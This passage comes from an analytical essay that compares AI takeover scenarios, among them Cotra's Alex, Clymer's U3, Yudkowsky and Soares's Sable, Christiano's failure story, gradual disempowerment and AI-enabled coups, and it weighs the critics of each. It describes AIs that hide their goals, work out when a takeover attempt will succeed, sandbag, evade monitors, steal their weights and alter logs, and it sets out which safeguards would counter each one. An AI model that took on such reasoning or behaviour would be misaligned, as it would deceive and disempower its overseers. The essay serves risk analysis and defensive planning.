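or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than (*C* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*). Suppose *C* is 90, *W* is 100 and *L* is 0. Alex should then wait until it is more than 90% sure of success. Now suppose Magma catches an early attempt and gives it a large penalty, which is how Cotra expects a naive company to respond. If *L* falls to −100, the threshold rises to 190/200, or 95%. The numbers are invented, and a takeover that secured high rewards forever would be worth much more than 100. With *W* at 1,000, the penalty raises the threshold from 9% to about 17%. Either way, Alex learns to be more patient. The penalty does deter it for a while,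 but its chance of success keeps rising as it gets more capable.

Magma's staff might therefore notice a few clumsy attempts and then no more. Cotra says optimists would take this as proof that training had worked, while pessimists would suspect that the model had learned to hide. She thinks undisputed evidence might come only months before a takeover attempt, or after it. Recovery becomes impossible if, by the time the engineers realize what Alex is planning, it can stop them from changing its rewards.

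Cotra did not think this exact story was likely. She expected slower progress, more specialized models, and training that continued while companies used their models, with no clear line between lab and deployment. She thought powerful AI of this kind had a more than 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and considered it plausible within 15 to 30.

Later writers dropped some of her simplifications. *AI 2027* replaces her single giant training run with a series of models, which work inside the company long before any release. The sealed lab is also out of date. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that people used to assure them nobody would be foolish enough to connect a smart AI to the internet. Without a sealed lab, a developer has no single release day for its final checks.

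### U3's secret takeover

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is a story by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, summarized here from a catalogue's abstract. It starts in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Their developer uses repeated rounds of self-improvement to train a far stronger model, U3, which soon automates the company's research. People worry about U3's aims and can't make sense of its internal reasoning, but the company carries on because of commercial and international competition.

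U3, the AI in this story, pretends to cooperate, becomes superintelligent and secretly gains control of its developer's infrastructure. Later it spreads beyond the company. The best chance of regaining control is before it spreads, while it still needs the developer's cluster. After that, retaking the developer's machines would leave the copies elsewhere running.

### Sable's escape

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The middle part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of Sable, a model built by a company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable, unlike earlier models, has a humanlike long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers, and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. One night, Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that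 do most AI computing. Its task is to solve hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out.

In notes on its video retelling of the story, AI in Context quotes the book's estimate of how much thinking this allows. Sable produces a hundred strings of numbers per second on each GPU, so over 57,600 seconds it produces

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion

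of them. If each were worth one English word, a person would need at least 14,000 years to think as much.

Sable starts with this computing power and no internet access. It puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics (6.5% of the total, if each GPU runs one) and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks. After an hour, its thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer reliably recognize thoughts about escape. Sable realizes it could achieve more if it were free. It can't leave yet, so it shapes its work on the problems to make the next round of training spread its plan to future copies. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because a proof would attract attention.

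In the morning, the engineers see only good results. They train Sable on those results and release it to corporate customers days later. The copies on the customers' networks begin to coordinate. They steal the model weights from Galvanic, and Sable sets up an unmonitored copy of itself on 2,000 GPUs elsewhere.

Sable can't safely make itself smarter, because further training might change its goals, so it faces the same alignment problem as its developer, Galvanic. It breaks back into the company, replaces the weights of a smaller forthcoming model, Sable-mini, with weights of its own design, and alters the logs. Galvanic then releases Sable-mini, now in effect Sable's agent, to the public.

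After leaving with 1% of the GPUs it used on its first night, Sable spends months gathering money and influence and sabotaging rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. People devote every GPU in the world to Sable-mini because it can design treatments, and Sable gains the use of them. People also accept robots in place of the workers who have died. Sable becomes a superintelligence three years after its first night, when it comes to understand its own design.

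Yudkowsky and Soares place the point of no return early, when Galvanic carries on despite warning signs. They admit the company's carelessness is "one of the weakest points in the story", but expect real companies to be worse. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they explain that they had Galvanic use AI supervisors and honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) so that Sable would have something to overcome.

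*Why did you pick this setup?* describes the story as one illustration among many possible ones, chosen partly because a story set in the near future is easier to write. It presents only the ending as a forecast, not the events that lead there. It compares this to playing against a strong chess program, where a player can't foresee the program's moves but can be confident of losing.

### Whether an AI would stay or leave

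Alex wants control of Magma's data center because it holds the copies, the records and the means of changing them. U3 uses the data center as a temporary base. Sable wants to leave Galvanic's data center, though it returns when it needs something. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* stays to shape its successor.

Like Agent-4, an AI has less reason to wait once its developer stops trusting it. *C* might then fall from 90 to 10, which, with *W* and *L* unchanged, would lower the threshold for an attempt from 90% to 10%. A developer that finds evidence against its model would therefore be wise to restrict the model's access before discussing the evidence anywhere the model could read it.

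Leaving is also expensive. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025), a MIRI researcher's defense of the book, quotes a mid-2025 price of about $30,000 for one leading AI chip. At that price, Sable's 2,000 GPUs would cost $60 million, and Sable would still have only a hundredth of the GPUs Galvanic gave it for one night. An AI might get some of the independence it wants without leaving. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, the safety researcher describes an AI that writes so much of a developer's code, so quickly, that it can use a large share of the computing power unmonitored while its overseers are still trying to follow what is going on.

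Different safeguards matter in each case:

| The data center is | Story | Safeguards that matter most | Effect of switching off the developer's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize | Alex | Reward records and logs that the AI can't edit; a physical way to cut the power | Could stop the AI, if humans act before it can defend the site |
| A temporary base | U3 | Accounting for all computing time, including time no approved job is using | Could stop the AI until copies run elsewhere |
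| A place to leave | Sable | Protection of the weights; limits on outgoing traffic; checks that the released model is the one the company trained | Little, once the weights are gone |

The usefulness of limiting outgoing traffic depends on the AI's aim. Sable's weights fill eight terabytes. If Galvanic's network let out at most 10 megabytes per second, copying them would take 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, during which someone might notice. The same limit would barely hinder Alex, which wants to control what is already inside the network. Logs that the AI can't alter are more widely useful, because Alex invents records, Sable changes them to cover its tracks, and U3's takeover works only as long as it stays secret.

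After an escape, a developer would also have to show that no copy of the AI had got away. When an OpenAI system escaped its test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to show this, while conceding that a hidden copy was not very likely. (Cotra was among those who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research.) If the AI had tried to control only the original cluster, inspecting that cluster might have been enough.

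The number of chips an AI would need also affects public policy. An AI that could survive on a few thousand stolen or rented chips could hide in many places, and Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight top-end GPUs. *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), a critical review of their book, calls their proposals "draconian" and argues that they follow from a very specific view of how dangerous AI will arrive. If an AI needed one of the world's largest clusters to be dangerous, inspectors could concentrate on far fewer sites.

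### Objections to the stories

Some critics doubt that an AI would want to take over. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things, although the reviewer later added that new experiments by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Collier accepts that AI could be dangerous but questions whether its aims would be alien. She notes that developers train models on human writing and that the models' known faults often have familiar causes. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back. She adds that current methods have made openly hostile behavior very rare.

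Cotra had already considered the possibility of a kind AI. An Alex that wanted to help people would still have lost reward whenever honesty displeased a grader, so to survive training it would have had to do whatever earned reward, like any other Alex. It would behave the same way in the lab whatever it wanted, and nothing in training would particularly favor the kind version. This also answers Collier's point about good behavior, since Cotra expects a schemer to behave well too. But if good behavior can't count against her argument, people will need some other kind of evidence to test it.

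In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and the Sable story in place of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the earlier, theoretical part of the book. That is a fair defense of the story, but it means the story gives readers who reject the theory no independent reason to worry.

A second dispute concerns how suddenly and secretly Sable becomes dangerous. Collier argued in her review that the book depends on AI rapidly improving itself until it far surpasses humanity. Harms replied that Sable can't improve itself much until humans have lost, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that her wording had been inaccurate but kept the main objection. She wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight"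 with a new ability and desire to escape, and that if progress were gradual, people could learn from weaker models first.

Another commenter answered with passages from the book. Models had been having thoughts about avoiding retraining since 2024, and Sable was the first one capable enough to act on them. Galvanic's own engineers had given Sable its numerical reasoning. But a different commenter pointed out that Sable does develop a new way of thinking during the run, which both improves its abilities and prevents the monitors from following its thoughts. Collier is right that the plot needs both changes to happen together.

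Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, finds the takeover story solid but objects that a company with a new way of linking machines would probably test it on gradually larger numbers of them. If Galvanic had started with 1,000 GPUs and kept doubling, it would have done eight smaller runs before reaching 200,000, each a chance to catch Sable plotting while it was weaker. Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt, doubts that this would have saved a company as incautious as he expects real ones to be. AI in Context removed several of the story's novelties for its video, in which Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. This suggests that the plot doesn't need a new kind of AI, though the video can't show that the monitors would fail.

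Harms also denies that gradual progress would give humanity more than one chance. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Earlier space missions are useful practice, but the first attempt to deflect the asteroid still has to work. Similarly, people can learn something from a weak AI that tries to take over and fails, but they still won't have experience of one strong enough to succeed. Collier replies that this assumes any misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. She expects that AIs across a wide range of abilities will be better than human experts but still unable to defeat everybody, and that what happens in that range will depend on how people respond.

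She is particularly skeptical about the biology. The biologists she consulted doubted that anyone could do such work without many slow real-world experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares's general answer to such objections, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, is that they chose an especially slow path and that an escaped AI would have many others.

That answer is stronger if the paths can fail separately. If an AI had ten independent paths, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If all ten depended on the same slow laboratory work, and the AI had only a 20% chance of completing that work undetected, its overall chance could not exceed 20%.

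The philosopher William MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at "high, but not extremely high", giving 1% to 40% as an example. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he asks how anyone can be sure that all the safety work people might do, including with help from advanced AI, will be insufficient. Shlegeris likewise expects AI much stronger than today's to exist for some time before superintelligence arrives, giving people more experience of AI misbehaving and more opportunities to reduce the risk. But he thinks the book concentrates too much on superintelligence, because humans might give up control, deliberately or not, to AIs far less capable than Sable becomes in the book's story.

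## Scenarios of gradual transfer, human seizure and continued human control

Agent-4, Alex, U3 and Sable each have a goal their developers would not allow, and each eventually acts on it. Control of a data center could also shift without an AI plotting against its developer. People could give up control gradually, or a few people could take it from the rest with the help of an obedient AI. Or control could stay roughly where it is, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect.

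### A world with no bad news

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in 2021. "Outer" alignment is the problem of rewarding an AI for what people really want. Christiano assumes that the AIs in his story pursue what their training rewarded, so none has a hidden goal like Alex's. The AIs first run factories, warehouses and construction. They soon design new AIs and order giant clusters, which automated funds pay for and robots build.

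People soon can't tell why one design is better than another, so they judge the AIs by results. There are some early scandals. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and tamper with communications so that everything looks fine. People respond sensibly to each case by penalizing the AI once they find out, adding cameras, and auditing the auditors. These fixes work, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have.

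This training has taught the AIs to make sure that nobody reports trouble. As long as people can detect trouble on their own, the surest way to prevent reports is to prevent the trouble. But AIs gradually build and maintain most of the sensors, networks and auditing systems. Someone who takes a factory apart finds components they can't understand. AI auditors report that all is well, while AIs trained to be more skeptical always find a problem but can never explain it.

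Eventually the machines break the sensors, seize the data centers and replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Humans keep formal control almost to the end. Chief executives still decide what to delegate, and they can sound as if they understand the business because their AI assistants write their talking points. For a long time, people could also shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant. People become like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, and they also can no longer tell when the AIs' proposals have stopped being good for them.

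Christiano later described another way people lose understanding. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that someone who deploys an AI today often has to understand its job quite well, but that AI may well take over deployment too. For example, an engineer who installs a scheduling program on a cluster knows roughly what it is for, but there may be no such engineer if an AI chooses, installs and adjusts the program.

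Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. He thought it assumed a harder alignment problem and a more competent society than he expected, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. A reader asked why it contained war games but no actual wars. Christiano found it likely that things would become "a complete mess much earlier". He also left out the alignment research that AIs might do along the way, which could change the outcome greatly.

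One of Christiano's variations matters more for data centers than his main story. In it, each AI cares only about its own training score, so it has to seize only the hardware it runs on, rather than every camera in the world. He expects that kind of failure to come somewhat earlier.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and coauthors, extends the idea from training to whole societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do what people do, that incentive weakens. A state that no longer relies on its citizens' labor has little reason to keep representing them, and a culture made mostly by AI may no longer favor ideas that are good for humans. When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in the others. Kulveit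 and his coauthors argue that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

The argument is about societies, but it also applies to an AI developer. Engineers can influence a decision by objecting to it because the company would suffer if they left. Once AI does nearly all the research, as at OpenBrain by late 2027, their leaving would hardly matter, so they would lose that influence even if nobody took away their right to object.

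The same thing can happen between one person and one AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concerns a system that can only talk. Such a system becomes an actor at the rate at which its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect that rate. Suppose a manager checks half of an AI's recommendations about a cluster in the first week. Nothing goes wrong, so each week she checks a tenth fewer than the week before. After 26 weeks she is checking

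0.5 × 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.03

or 3% of them. The AI's official level of authority is still advice, and its permissions haven't changed. A test before launch could have shown that no single recommendation would do much harm, and it would have missed what happened over the six months.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or leave a few humans very powerful. People will no longer earn wages, but some will still own the machines. If their AIs are aligned, these owners can ask them to invest their money and to warn them when they are about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, would lose power unwittingly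 while truthful superintelligent advisers were warning them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that Davidson assumes formal power will keep producing real power. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected money that the king could spend, but the king now has little say in it. An AI that serves an institution might likewise leave the person nominally in charge with no role beyond signing documents. Another participant objected that British kings lost power by force, since one was executed and another deposed before later ones gave way. That history looks more like a series of seizures, followed by concessions to avoid further ones, than like a loss of power that the kings failed to notice.

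Who keeps control depends largely on whom the AI is aligned to. Suppose a developer trains the AI that runs its cluster to serve "the company". If the chief executive orders something that the AI judges bad for the company, it may refuse, and the chief executive has lost effective control to an AI that is working as designed. If the company instead trains the AI to obey the chief executive, the board and the staff lose control. Davidson asks why the people in charge would ever accept the first arrangement, but his answer protects only those people.

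The two sides also disagree about competition. A defender of the paper imagines two teams of humans and AIs, of which only the more powerful will survive the week. Team A tells its AI to win. Team B tells its AI to win and to make sure that the humans stay in charge. If the extra condition makes Team B any less powerful, Team A wins, but its humans are no longer in power. A critic answers that handing over decisions is harmless if people still get to use what is gained, and that Team A's humans could take back control after the week if their AI were well aligned. The thought experiment therefore shows a strong incentive to hand over operations, but it doesn't show that humans lose anything unless the AI is somewhat misaligned.

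Davidson goes further and suggests it may be a mistake *not* to hand over control to aligned AI, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes control over AI from control over the things people care about, and allows that humanity might keep one without the other. Hospital patients, for example, need their operations to take place and an effective way to complain if they don't, but they don't need to run the computing cluster that schedules the operations.

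Davidson's other main objection is that people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged, with help from powerful AI. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of fast AI systems would be researching alignment for years, and they would probably either fix the misalignment or turn out to be sabotaging the research, in which case the danger would be an ordinary takeover.

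In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related objection from sociology. He argues that scenarios such as Kulveit's include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. Society in these scenarios slides toward disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted, redirected or fought over new technology. This is a good objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* but a weaker one to Christiano's story, in which people do push back. Their corrections train the AIs to hide trouble, and resistance helps only if the people resisting can still find out what is going on.

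### A few people and an obedient AI

Most coups need many helpers to pass on orders, keep communications running and guard the doors, and any of them may refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government or a military leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that systems pass their tests, go into use across the government and later obey someone else. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than any opponent.

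The effect of replacing staff is easy to underestimate. Say that a plot needs 40 people, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If AI that always obeys replaces 36 of them, only four people can refuse, and the chance that anyone does falls to about 19%. If the AI were instead as likely to refuse as each person, the chance would rise only to 23%. The 36 jobs would go to copies of one model, which would probably all obey or all refuse, so together they would count as one extra person.

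A real plot might survive one refusal, and people in an organization influence each other, so the 87% is too high. But an AI developer would start with far fewer people than an army, especially if it restricted access to its most sensitive research as sharply as OpenBrain does. Most of those with access would probably not need to know about a plot carried out on the cluster.

An obedient AI does not solve this problem, because it obeys the plotters. If it is aligned only in the narrow sense of doing what its user wants, its alignment makes it more useful to them. The copies' uniformity could instead help prevent an illegal seizure of power if the developer trained the model to refuse to take part in one. Thirty-six frightened officials could not be expected to all refuse, but every copy of such a model would.

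That defense depends on who controls the cluster. Someone who can start training jobs and replace model weights could train the refusals out, or run a separate copy that was never trained to refuse. Someone who can also edit the logs could do this without leaving a record. The chief executive may already have the right to run the company's cluster. In that case, the seizure would begin when the executive used the cluster to take powers that belonged to the board, the government or the public.

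In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, shared logs guard against such a plot within the committee, but people outside the committee have far fewer ways to watch its members.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* accepted that a successful human coup would be some evidence that the AIs were aligned, since they could have kept the power instead of giving it to the plotters. However, the commenter thought that a coup attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the seizure, and could hardly ask other people to monitor it.

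### Why control might stay with people

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main case for continued human control in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from innovation, which means making products with those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread through society, which may require changes to organizations, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides on the same argument illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Some people then begin making simple apps with it, and much later everyone might have software tailored to them.

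Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and a better model removes few of them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a small example from ChatGPT. Nearly a year after the release of models that "think" before answering, hardly anyone used them. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. Institutions can be much slower than users. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs are well known.

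The two authors therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They don't expect self-improvement to change this, because although an AI can improve its own design, many of the limits on building and using it lie outside that design. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about safety, which they say one can accept or reject independently of the first. They hold that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough. Google's cooling AI is a modest example, since people could limit what it did without establishing what it "wanted". Narayanan and Kapoor would extend this approach to far more capable systems. Organizations and laws would determine what power an AI gets, however clever it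 is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human authority to last because they doubt that AI will greatly outperform people at the skills most useful for taking it away. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that by human ability they had always meant what people can do with tools, including computers and AI, so better AI improves human performance too. That is true of a forecaster who uses AI, but it is less reassuring about persuasion, because the target of a clever argument may have no AI at hand, or may have only the AI that is making the argument.

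The most serious difficulty with applying slow diffusion to data centers is that it describes the rest of the economy much better than it describes an AI developer. A hospital has to buy a product, train its staff and satisfy regulators, while a developer can start using its own model internally as soon as it finishes training. The developer's engineers built the model, already work with it all day, and may not need anyone's permission to use it. Even Google's cooling AI went from advice to direct control in only two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits may well slow the resulting research, but an AI could still have all the permissions on the cluster.

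*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes a different step in the argument. It says Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and then to the claim that it is normal. Gradual effects at the start would not establish either of the later claims. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are making a weaker claim, that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they never promised dull or predictable results. But AI differs from a general-purpose technology like electricity in that an AI system can request more permissions.

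Slow change also doesn't prevent drift. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a world in which chief executives leave many decisions, including high-level strategy, to AI. The contributor suggests that this might not require anything close to general human-level intelligence, because a collection of narrower systems could do it. Such a world could fit Narayanan and Kapoor's description for years. Every firm would have adopted AI at its own pace and humans would hold all the formal authority, but AI would make many of the decisions.

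In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on*, that the framework was correct and useful unless there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He added that he wasn't very worried about self-improvement. The following month, he and Kapoor published an essay, listed in their *At a glance*, with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. By contrast, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark had written in May, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), that he had reluctantly come to believe AI would automate AI research from end to end, and that the future beyond that point would be nearly impossible to forecast. If Clark is right, this automation could cause the kind of discontinuity for which Narayanan made an exception.

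### Two routes described in 2026

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball expects the effective workforce of each leading lab to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nearly all the additions would be AIs. Because people already struggle to keep track of new models, Ball thinks that AI could start improving dramatically faster without most of the public and most policymakers noticing, especially early on, and that pundits would dismiss automated research as another empty promise.

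Ball calls this "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology", and it is the less dramatic of the possibilities he considers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the pace of research and how people perceive it, and no AI takes over a cluster in it. But Davidson and Jedlička both rely on people responding to problems as they emerge, which people can't do in Ball's scenario if a problem emerges inside a few companies and looks from outside like a disappointing product launch.

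Jedlička's own proposal, the "social singularity", is almost the opposite. It is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near, whether or not one is. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People might organize for or against AI, countries might adopt it at very different speeds, and some people might become attached to it while others rebel against being pushed into using it. The course of AI could then branch, reverse or jump.

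Jedlička does not work out what this would mean for a data center, and it could have opposite effects. Protesters or a frightened government might force a developer to cut back an AI's permissions. But a government that wrongly believed a rival was about to delegate control of its clusters to AI might order its own companies to do so first, and the rival might then do the same, though it had never planned to.

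### The scenarios compared

In the table, "unstated" marks what a scenario leaves out, and "inferred" marks an interpretation. Several scenarios are about whole economies or governments, so they give few details about clusters.

| Scenario | Route | Operations transferred | Who decides | Dates | Human role | First visible sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Drift, then delegation | Cybersecurity and daily running, later all computing power | Company leaders, then a committee | September 2027 to 2030 | Approving high-level decisions | Agent-4 does better safety work when researchers add noise | AI kills nearly everyone |
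| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Drift, partly reversed; later delegation | The same at first; later, AI research | The committee | From October 2027 | A committee keeps effective control | The same | A small group controls the AI |
| Cotra's Alex | Delegation, then seizure | Research on chips, robots and AI | Magma, then Alex | Unstated for the story | Rewarding crude results | Perhaps a few clumsy attempts | AI takeover |
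| Clymer's U3 | Seizure | Research; U3 secretly takes the infrastructure | The company, then U3 | About two years from early 2025 | Carrying on despite worries | Reasoning that nobody can follow | AI takeover |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Seizure by escape | None; it has the use of 200,000 GPUs for a night | Galvanic, then Sable | Unstated; three years to superintelligence | Training and releasing it | Warning signs that Galvanic disregards | Humanity loses |
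| Christiano's 2021 story | Drift, ending in seizure | Design and construction of clusters, auditing, defense | Many firms and governments separately | No calendar dates; about three years once the world gets strange | Judging by results | Frauds that people catch and correct | Humans are dead or powerless |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Drift | Unstated for clusters; work, culture and government | Nobody in particular | Unstated | Shrinks in every area | Institutions need fewer people (inferred) | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |
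| *AI-enabled coups* | Seizure by people | Military, government and laboratory jobs | A leader or small group | No fixed date | A few command; the rest can't refuse | Possibly none, if the loyalty is secret (inferred) | Rule by a few |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Continued human control | Unstated for clusters; many tasks, slowly | Firms, regulators and lawmakers | Over decades | Deciding what power AI gets | Abilities improve faster than use (inferred) | People keep authority; the more distant future is left open |
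| Ball's unnoticed acceleration | Delegation of research (inferred) | Research and engineering; cluster permissions unstated | The leading labs | Within a year or two of February 2026 | Unstated | Perhaps none that the public notices | Much faster progress; who keeps control is unstated |
| Jedlička's social singularity | A social break that could speed up or stop a transfer | Unstated | Governments, movements and the public | Unstated | Resisting, competing or adapting | Conflict over what people expect AI to do (inferred) | Open |

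## How fast the scenarios assume research will be automated

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI better than the best human coder in March 2027, and by September a misaligned AI is running its cybersecurity. The timetable assumes, as several other scenarios do, that AI will automate AI research too quickly for companies and governments to adapt. If the same progress took fifteen years, the Oversight Committee could commission a study of Agent-4, wait for the results and still have time to reconsider its decision. If algorithmic progress were 50 times faster than normal, a board that met every three months would have twelve and a half years of ordinary progress to catch up on at each meeting.

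Some scenarios would still work if automation were much slower. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions could take decades to stop needing people. But Clymer's U3 goes from automating research to taking over in about two years, so its developer has little time to work out what it has built.

Developers take the prospect of automated research seriously. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI that designs its own successor without human help, had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company said that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. A month later, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and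 colleagues, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

### From coding to research

Much of AI research is programming, so an AI that programs well lets researchers test more ideas. If AI can also choose the ideas and interpret the results, the developer no longer has to wait for people at any stage. The research then produces a better AI, which does the next round faster.

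AI 2027 estimates the two halves of this process separately. Its *Timelines Forecast* covers the time until a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast builds on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

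Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), lists the best model's time horizon as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings, in about four years. At a steady pace, each doubling would have taken about four and a half months. Another year at that pace would bring the horizon to roughly 73 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

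METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks used to measure time horizons come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI with a 12-hour horizon therefore cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in 12 hours, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also bases the human times on someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an engineer who knows the code might need far less time.

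The measurements are also becoming less precise as models improve. In March 2026, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone could often make an estimate twice or half what it should be, so the 12-hour estimate could really be 6 or 24. Fitting a different reasonable curve to the same data would lower the figure for recent models by up to 35%.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* covers what happens after the superhuman coder. There the authors divided the time that humans alone would need for each step by the rising progress multiplier, assuming no increase in the computing power used for training. They used ranges instead of single numbers, but single numbers show how the method works. Suppose that humans would need four years, or 48 months, for each of three steps, and that the multiplier is 5 during the first, 25 during the second and 100 during the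 third. The total time is

48/5 + 48/25 + 48/100 ≈ 9.6 + 1.9 + 0.5 = 12 months.

With the assumed multipliers, twelve years of human research take one year, about as long as AI 2027 gives for the whole progression from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The first step takes four-fifths of that year. If its multiplier were 2.5 instead of 5, the total would rise to almost 22 months, while halving the last multiplier would add only two weeks. A forecast of this kind therefore depends far more on how much the first superhuman coders speed up research than on what superintelligence can do.

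### Whether scarce computing power limits the gain

A research project might take 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking, coding and analyzing and 10 waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the first part 50 times faster, it takes 1.8 days. The waiting still takes 10, so the whole project takes 11.8 days, and the speedup is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5.

Even an AI that did its work instantly could speed up the project at most tenfold, because the ten days of waiting would remain. Under this rule, Agent-4 could reach its multiplier of 50 only if waiting made up at most 2% of the original time.

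The best argument that computing power will limit the gain is that a cleverer researcher doesn't make the chips run faster. A developer that already uses all its chips can't run a hundred times as many experiments just because it has a hundred times as many ideas. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers applied the same reasoning to code. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of useful code needs its share of that work, then even instant coding can at most double the useful code they produce.

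The opposing argument is that the ten days aren't fixed. With far more time to think about each experiment, a researcher can choose better ones, find bugs before launching them, test ideas on smaller models and stop hopeless runs early. Labor then partly replaces computing power. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a formula called Cobb–Douglas. If labor and computing power matter equally, it becomes

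progress = √(labor × computing power)

so a hundred times the labor with the same chips gives ten times the progress. Each further gain costs more labor, but there is no ceiling.

| Speedup of the human part | Total speedup if 10% of the time is fixed | Total speedup under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
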